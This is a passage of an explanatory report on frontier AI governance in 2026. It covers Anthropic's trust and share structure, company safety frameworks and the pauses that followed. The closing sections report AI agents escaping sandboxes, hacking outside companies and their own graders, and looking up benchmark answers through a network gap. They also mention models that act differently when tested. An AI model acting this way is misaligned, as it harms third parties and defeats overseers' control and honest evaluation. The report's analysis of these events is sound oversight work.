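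Only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains from the original group. The others are Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Bernanke joined in July 2026, when Anthropic still planned to fill a fifth seat, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Cuéllar helped lead California's working group on frontier models, as CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* noted.

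None of the four trustees is a technical AI safety researcher. Christiano is one, but he has left the trust and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's stock market prospectus for the blog thezvi, concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. A judge and a central banker may be good at choosing directors, but if managers and outside critics disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, these trustees would have to rely on someone else's technical judgement. The trust also gets only modest funding from Anthropic to cover its expenses.

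### What the trust can and cannot do

At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three once the company had raised $6 billion. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven, with four seats elected by the trust. The trustees can apparently remove the directors they elected at any time without giving a reason.

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained. They would have to persuade the four directors they elected, or replace any who refused, and those four could then outvote the other three. At OpenAI in 2023, the directors themselves guarded the mission, so four of them could act in a day. Anthropic's arrangement requires two groups to agree, which makes a hasty dismissal less likely but also slows down a justified one.

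The trust's majority also depends on its seats being full. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026 and that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the company charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, the trustees had the power to elect a majority of the board but did not have one in place. They could have restored it by filling the seat.

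Even careful readers disagreed about which directors the trust had elected. In the spring, Fried and Reiter counted Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, among the four directors it had elected. In October, loops listed her among the directors elected by ordinary shareholders, and worked out by elimination that the trust had chosen Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. According to the prospectus, both Amodeis hold seats that the trust does not fill.

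Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trust cannot hold back a model. The trustees have a right to notice, such as five days' warning of certain major transactions, and Anthropic must tell them before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to someone else. They can then ask the directors they elected to intervene. The board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to The Standard.

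Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's to put profit first, because no mission-only rule covers their safety decisions. They only have to balance profit against other interests, including the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In the invented race, they could legally count the harm of 8 to outsiders in full, or give it very little weight against the extra 5 from rushing.

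Outsiders could do little about that second choice. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe duties to the company and its stockholders, not to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. Two attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because they supervise charities, but that supervision does not cover the trust, which is not a charity. Large stockholders who have held their shares long enough can go to court to enforce the trust's terms. Anthropic and its lawyers wrote those terms without needing a regulator's approval.

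### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock, and the company is offering only Class A to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
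| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of all votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic says the arrangement has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Its parts are more familiar, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with the structures that keep Zuckerberg and Musk in control of their companies, and with that of the New York Times.

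Class F consists of a single share, owned by a company called Founder LLC. Each founder who remains in that company has one vote on how to use the share, regardless of the size of their stake, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic start selling an image generator, a product it has chosen not to develop. Four founders oppose the proposal, while the other three and every public investor support it. Founder LLC then casts the Class F share's entire 50.1 per cent of the vote against it. The proposal fails even if every Class A share is voted in favour, because those shares together carry 49.9 per cent.

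The same four people could decide who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control. They could also block a takeover that needed shareholders' approval. Issuing more shares would not dilute their 50.1 per cent. Their stake in the profits is far smaller. In early 2026 each founder owned slightly less than 2 per cent of the company, and the founders together owned less than 14 per cent.

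A founder leaves Founder LLC by dying, quitting or selling too many shares, and the company can also remove a founder for cause. The special voting power begins to end when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Until then, the number of members needed for a majority falls as members leave, so with three left, two could direct the 50.1 per cent. Because successors count as well, the special voting power may continue after the founders themselves have gone.

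Once Class F has gone, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Public shareholders would then have more say, but an investor would still need several years to change the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

The founders also help nominate directors. Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard reported that Anthropic is using this exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee.

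### Who can override the trust

Accounts differ on who can override the trust, partly because Anthropic has changed its share structure. Lawyers who advised on the trust explained in 2023 that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. Anthropic calls this power a failsafe. When Fried and Reiter, who call it a kill switch, wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not revealed the size of the majority. The trustees and stockholders can also change the trust by agreement.

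The charter that loops examined in October contained no such override. It allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock consented. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement that may bind the trust's choice of directors was public, so anyone assessing the trustees' independence at that point lacked the two most important documents.

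On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove most of the directors, and that employees vote only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the full document that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. On this reading, four founders who can outvote all the public investors still cannot remove the trustees by themselves.

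Outside investors probably can no longer use the override alone. If it counts votes in the same way as a general shareholder vote, everyone other than Founder LLC holds 49.9 per cent of the votes, which is less than a simple majority. The override, which Fried and Reiter described as the investors' switch, would then need the founders' agreement.

This makes the staff important. Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes should often be less worried about their own wealth than the OpenAI employees who threatened to resign in 2023. They may still want a high share price, since it would give their charities more money, and they may trust the founders more than trustees they rarely meet.

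Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's special share disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to its mission. The directors would still have to follow the public benefit rules, but those rules only require them to balance several interests, and no trustee would remain to remove them for doing it badly.

### The money

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. It took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

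Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but $72.4 billion of that came from convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose in value on paper because the company had become more valuable. The operating loss is a better guide to the business. It was $1.26 billion for the first nine months of 2026, less than 4 per cent of revenue.

Most of the pressure comes from Anthropic's promised spending on computing. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, counted about $450 billion in cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. They include $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, payable whether or not Anthropic uses the computers. In wider counts, Kahawatungu put contracts with named suppliers at roughly $637 billion, and Mowshowitz put all computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

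Spread evenly, the $450 billion comes to $45 billion to $64 billion a year, or about $4 billion to $5 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $5.6 billion a month. If the company held back a new model and customers moved to a rival, it would still owe most of that money. In the hypothetical race, fixed costs like these make it much harder to survive on earnings of 1, though they don't change the gap between earning 5 and earning 1.

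On the other hand, Anthropic's cash would cover those payments for two to three years even with no revenue. Salaries and other costs would shorten this, and the payments will probably start low and rise. A delay of a few months would not bankrupt the company. Falling behind is the bigger fear. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to do so. Managers who believe this have a strong reason to hurry even when the company has plenty of cash.

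The listing adds shareholders who will watch the price every day. Anthropic was worth $965 billion at its funding round in May, and press estimates for the listing ranged from $1.5 trillion to more than $2 trillion. Investors paying that much expect rapid growth. The share structure prevents disappointed investors from voting managers out, but they can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise the additional money Mowshowitz thinks it will need.

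### Trustees who do too little, or too much

Many scholars expect guardians like Anthropic's trustees to do too little. A company needs investors, business partners, its founders and employees who own shares, and all of them have reasons to want profit. Trustees have no financial stake, so they have one less reason to go along with a bad decision, but they also get no reward for opposing these groups, even when they are right.

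Anthropic can point to profitable things it has declined to do. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and it chose not to build image or video generators, to leave more computing power for research and safety. These choices are better evidence about the founders than about the trustees, because the managers could have made them without the trust. Not building image generators may also make commercial sense for a company that sells mostly to programmers and firms.

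A subtler defence is that the trustees' power could work without being used, because directors who know they can lose their seats may pay more attention to safety. An uneventful record would therefore be consistent with either success or failure. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee has at least testified to two formal delays, but nothing comparable is public about Anthropic's trust.

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but they focus on the risk that guardians may do too much and defeat their own mission. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company. Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to let an independent board protect the ice cream maker's social mission and brand. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

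The two sides kept their disputes private for about 20 years, and the board sometimes got results. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that the closure would have devastated the local economy.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the firm that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because the board did not want its products sold in the territories that Israel had controlled since 1967. Opponents boycotted both companies, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the board and Unilever ended up in court. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever responded by giving the Israeli firm everything it needed to keep selling the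 ice cream permanently.

Fried and Reiter put the 2023 dismissal at OpenAI in the same category, because it nearly wiped out the investors and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start rival companies. Some other large companies have mission-driven owners but no such fights. The foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, for example, needs the company's profits to pay for its medical research and charity, whereas Anthropic's trustees might have to give up profits to serve their mission.

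Two conflicts are very little evidence for a theory, though Fried and Reiter looked for every company of this kind and found only three. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. The Ben & Jerry's case supports a narrower lesson than the one they draw. By their own account, the board's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainable farming, fair trade and charity, and the company's articles called for it to be nonpartisan. If so, the directors got into trouble more for straying from their mission than for pursuing it too hard. They then lost because Unilever still ran the business and could work around them.

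A clear and limited task should reduce that danger. Anthropic's trustees do not have one, since their goal of "the long-term benefit of humanity" could cover nearly anything. OpenAI's safety committee has a narrower job.

Fried and Reiter see the kill switch as a sensible remedy. Trustees who know that stockholders can remove them will avoid extreme decisions, and stockholders are unlikely to use the switch when humanity really is in danger. But the trustees might see a serious danger where stockholders, with a great deal of money at stake, see an unreasonable delay. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

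If Mowshowitz is right about the new structure, the founders and employees would now settle such a dispute. They know the technology far better than outside investors do. But the founders also run the company, and the trust exists partly to check them.

Fried and Reiter doubt that one or two guarded companies can do much good, because rivals will take the opportunities they give up. The invented race only partly supports this objection, since outsiders suffer a harm of 8 instead of 16 if company A waits and B rushes. The objection is much stronger if the danger comes from whichever company first builds a particular system, because A's restraint would then change who causes the harm and perhaps when, but not how much harm occurs.

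### Whether structure changes conduct

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are natural to compare because they build similar products under different legal structures. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the legal scholar Lévesque (2026) compared them to see whether structure affects what the companies do. The AI Now Institute, a research group on AI's effects on society, published the report in November. Google belongs to Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation. OpenAI has changed its structure twice, so one can also compare it with its earlier forms.

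All three say they want their AI to benefit humanity. Lévesque concluded that all three end up following the market and put financial interest ahead of the mission when the two conflict. This is mostly because AI is expensive, which keeps each company dependent on investors whatever its charter says.

That fits Anthropic's finances and the history of OpenAI's profit caps. It is harder to tell from three companies how much the structures matter. The companies compete for the same customers and chips, so similar behaviour could mean that the structures do nothing, or that competition cancels out most of their effect. A company could also choose profit in the end but still test its models for longer before then. Even if Anthropic did behave better than Google, the trust might not be the reason, because founders who worry about safety are more likely to set up a trust.

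Eleven days after the report came out, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. The delay went against the company's short-term financial interest, so it is evidence against the broadest version of Lévesque's conclusion. It is much weaker evidence that the trust works, because Amodei, who runs the company, announced the delay and could have made the same decision without any trustees.

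## Safety rules that companies write for themselves

Amodei delayed Anthropic's next model, but he might not have in a tighter race, and another chief executive might not have either. Companies publish safety frameworks to settle some of these decisions in advance. A framework states which dangers a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each wrote their own framework and can rewrite it.

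### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of AI ability that the company tracks for their dangers: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, an ability must be one that OpenAI can measure, it must give frontier AI a plausible way to cause a severe harm that was not possible before, and that harm must be immediate or beyond repair. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

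For each area, OpenAI then sets two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives someone with basic training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could do all the engineering for a biological threat by itself once connected to the right equipment.

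OpenAI uses automated tests to measure a model's dangerous abilities, and decides beforehand which scores would be a warning sign. It tests a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because an attacker would try to get round the refusals. It can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. The company reaches its verdict by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence rather than by any single score.

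A model at the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it. Examples are training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users and limiting access to people OpenAI trusts. At the Critical threshold, the safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it works out which safeguards would be enough. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, in September 2026, because of its cyber abilities (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

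For the final sign-off, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which management can accept or reject. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release.

Every later step depends on the company's estimate of what the model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated that model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version yet, but *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes some new practices.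 Staff now write safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

### From a White House promise to written policies

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers before release and let outside experts take part. They did not say what result would make them hold a model back. "Responsible Scaling Policies" were meant to fill this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, with proposing them first.

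Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Governments could not enforce these promises.

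The companies soon began revising their frameworks. OpenAI's first version covered persuasion, the danger that a model might manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which OpenAI published before a summit in Paris in February 2025, still listed persuasion. Two months later OpenAI stopped tracking it in the framework, saying that it did not fit its own definition of severe harm, and left it to other company rules.

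Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the policy during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It changed some of the tests specified in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged the risk minimal each time. Its remedies included lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the fixed margin with informal estimates.

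These lapses were small, and outsiders would probably never have heard of them if Anthropic had kept quiet. But Anthropic itself wrote the rule, found the breach, judged it harmless and then relaxed the rule.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections would keep the risk below acceptable levels. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in a complete rewrite of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026.

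The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". For example, once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to show that even its chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes keeping central records of all critical development work, using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and publishing what it finds.

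When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but passing does not prove that they are dangerous. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Second, the US government had turned away from safety and towards competitiveness and growth. Third, companies may be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. RAND considers its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible", and expects developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

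To its credit, Anthropic chose not to define the later protections so loosely that it was sure to comply, because that would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It also made the change before the old promise had become very hard to keep.

Anthropic's deeper argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research, so the world may end up less safe. This does not follow from the invented race, where A's waiting halves the harm to outsiders even if B rushes. A's pause would make outsiders worse off only if it made B more dangerous or prevented safety research worth more than the harm avoided. Either may be true of a pause by Anthropic, but the company has an obvious interest in believing so. By its own account, the situation it describes had not yet arisen when it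 changed the policy.

Anthropic has added to what its safety policy requires it to disclose. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. At least 200 employees get an unredacted copy, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

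The policy also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold back a model, but only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with the risks that other developers create anyway. Both the board and the trust must then approve the Risk Report. The board could remove this veto by changing the policy, which requires consulting the trustees but not getting their consent. The trustees' protection against this is that they can replace most of the directors.

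### When a rival takes less care

The table compares the three frameworks. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind it uses their 2025 versions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangers have thresholds? | Known and novel biological or chemical weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; self-improvement | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; AI that evades human control |
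| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can delay a release | Google's internal governance bodies |
| When may the company do less? | It makes no unconditional promise to meet its industry-wide standards | When a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | When other companies do not adopt similar protections |

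The first time OpenAI declared a model Critical, the danger was cyberattacks. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company still limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber abilities. This shows that a company can be more careful than its framework requires.

OpenAI's clause is the most specific. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area, as long as doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must publicly admit that it has done so. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to back this up.

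These conditions would keep OpenAI's safeguards stronger than those of its least careful rival, but that rival would still determine how far OpenAI could weaken them. If every other company had the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards to just above that rival's level. The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet than it looks, because once one dangerous model is on the market, the next company can nearly always argue that a second adds little risk.

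Google DeepMind's clause is broader. The company presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

Anthropic instead promises to do more in certain situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their protections, again delaying if necessary. In the invented race, the second promise means that A will wait if B waits, giving up the chance to earn 10 instead of 5. Two companies that kept this promise could escape the race, but each would need to know what the other was doing, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack that information.

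A model counts as "highly capable" only when Anthropic decides that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in an ordinary year triple both their computing power and how efficiently they use it, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

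OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's yardstick for a normal year is a ninefold gain, so a full year at five times that pace would bring a gain of about 59,000 times (9 to the fifth power). The comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines. An AI agent that does research better than humans would also meet OpenAI's threshold, and that could happen sooner.

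Anthropic revised its threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The threshold now does not count as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays steady because other sources have slowed. That is a reasonable way to identify runaway self-improvement, but it may also delay when Anthropic's promises about competitors take effect. Anthropic can make such revisions without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

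### One company, two biology thresholds

In September 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of the company's two biology thresholds, according to the system card, the safety report released with the model. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model for approved cybersecurity and biomedical organisations, had not crossed the higher threshold.

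A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and to use it. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world to develop such a weapon. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could take that specialist's place.

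Anthropic chose both definitions. It revised the higher one in May 2026, six months before applying it to Mythos 5.2, and said the aim was to describe the danger more accurately. Outsiders who preferred the old wording could complain but had no power to restore it.

Anthropic also had to interpret the evidence. Nobody can safely find out whether a team could build a new weapon by letting it try, so the company has to reason from tests of narrower skills. Anthropic says that when it cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it applies the protections. It judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

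Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Neither biology finding required an outside review. Anthropic must obtain one only when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review, and since April 2026 it has had to approve the reviewers.

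The protections for the lower threshold include classifiers, which are smaller AI models that screen conversations and block dangerous content. Anthropic also limits who can be exempted from the classifiers, pays people to find ways round its safeguards and guards against theft of the model. It first used this package, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025. In the same month it amended the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

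If Mythos 5.2 had crossed the higher threshold, Anthropic would have had to extend protections at least this strong to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats, but it would not have had to stop development. If OpenAI found that a model had reached its Critical threshold for biology, it would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's rule is much stronger as written, but it also gives the people who make the finding a much better reason to avoid it. A company that judges its own models cannot easily escape this problem, because stricter consequences make it more tempting to decide that no model has crossed the threshold.

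### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all 12 safety frameworks that companies had published. They worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, and based their 65 weighted criteria on practice in other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion and gave the passages that supported the score, their reasons and a suggestion for improvement.

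Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, scored lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The graders also found that a company matching the best score among the 12 on every criterion would get 54 per cent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing dangers and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
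| Protecting against dangers | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, the part that needs the least new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. More than half scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Other industries have had internal auditors and risk executives for decades, so technical uncertainty is a poor excuse for leaving them out.

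Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them, and said they would take important actions, such as a pause, only when "appropriate". Most also scored close to zero for plans to find dangers they had not already listed. The graders found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

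This method would not detect a company that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it, or one that wrote a vague framework and behaved well. The scores also involve judgement, and one of the graders, Siméon Campos, led the earlier work on which the criteria are based. Matching nuclear power is a lot to ask of a young industry, but the 54 per cent is less open to that objection because it includes only measures that at least one AI company had already put in writing. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for a policy that the company replaced two months later.

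Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own practice than at helping outsiders hold them to account. The Mythos 5.2 finding fits that conclusion, since Anthropic's staff had a procedure to follow, while an outsider could read the definition of the threshold and still be unable to predict the verdict.

### Good faith and legitimacy

Better drafting would raise these scores without changing who holds the power. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies six tests from political theory to six ways of governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in US courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier companies. Two tests bear directly on self-written rules. An arrangement is legitimate if those who must live with its decisions could reasonably accept the reasons for them. It avoids domination if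 the people affected can challenge, review and override decisions, so that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives. Rost found that these two qualities came under strain more consistently across the six cases than the ability to correct an AI system or to withstand a crisis.

Good intentions do not satisfy either test. Even if Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 was honest, careful and correct, the people who would have died in an engineered epidemic had it been wrong had no part in the decision and no way to appeal against it. They depend on the company continuing to judge well. A government regulator also takes risks on behalf of people who have not agreed to them, but those people can vote out the government or take the regulator to court.

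Rost's ratings are one person's judgements of six cases, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The cases also do not show why voluntary commitments are weak. Frontier models may be too capable for overseers to assess properly, and some already change their behaviour when they notice they are being tested. Or the commitments may be weak because companies designed them that way. The second explanation is more encouraging, since someone else could design them differently.

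Defenders of the frameworks reply that the realistic alternative was no safety rules. When Anthropic published its first policy, no law required a company to test for these dangers or to announce what it would do about them. Anthropic says the policy led it to build the classifiers it now uses against biological misuse, and some other companies have introduced similar ones. Anthropic and GovAI both say the frameworks helped shape later laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says its framework still includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

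This is a good defence of having written the rules, because legislators could study policies that companies had already tried, which helps when officials know much less than the firms they regulate. It does not answer Rost's objection, because a useful rule can still leave the people it protects with no say in it. Companies can also most easily drop the practices that go beyond the law, as Anthropic did with its promise to hold back unsafe models whatever its rivals were doing.

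Anthropic's policy gives the final decision to its own executives. In the same policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers have to prove that their models are safe, and whether the proof is good enough.

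## The pauses of 2026: companies that slowed their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026 for safety reasons. Each company chose what to pause and when to resume, so the pauses are some of the best evidence of what a frontier company will give up voluntarily.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own AI, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky software, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, and that they had no safety guardrails because OpenAI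 expected them to stay inside it.

The accident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged every frontier company to act as if it had been its own. He was alarmed that a swarm of agents had worked together, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

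Other companies soon disclosed similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Anthropic had reported a fourth case by the end of September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta's model Muse hacked another company during a test. KTVU reported that Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

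### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described it as a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety. Axios described it more narrowly, as a two-week suspension of some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

That month OpenAI also found that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, at which point the company's own rules would require it to halt development. The accident and the rules both gave OpenAI reason to be careful at about the same time, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

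In September another agent reached the live internet. OpenAI was training it to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried other routes. It guessed that the question came from a well-known benchmark and searched the benchmark for the answer. It also found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to reach a public chatbot.

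After this happened on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI also said it would not resume training that model, although the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

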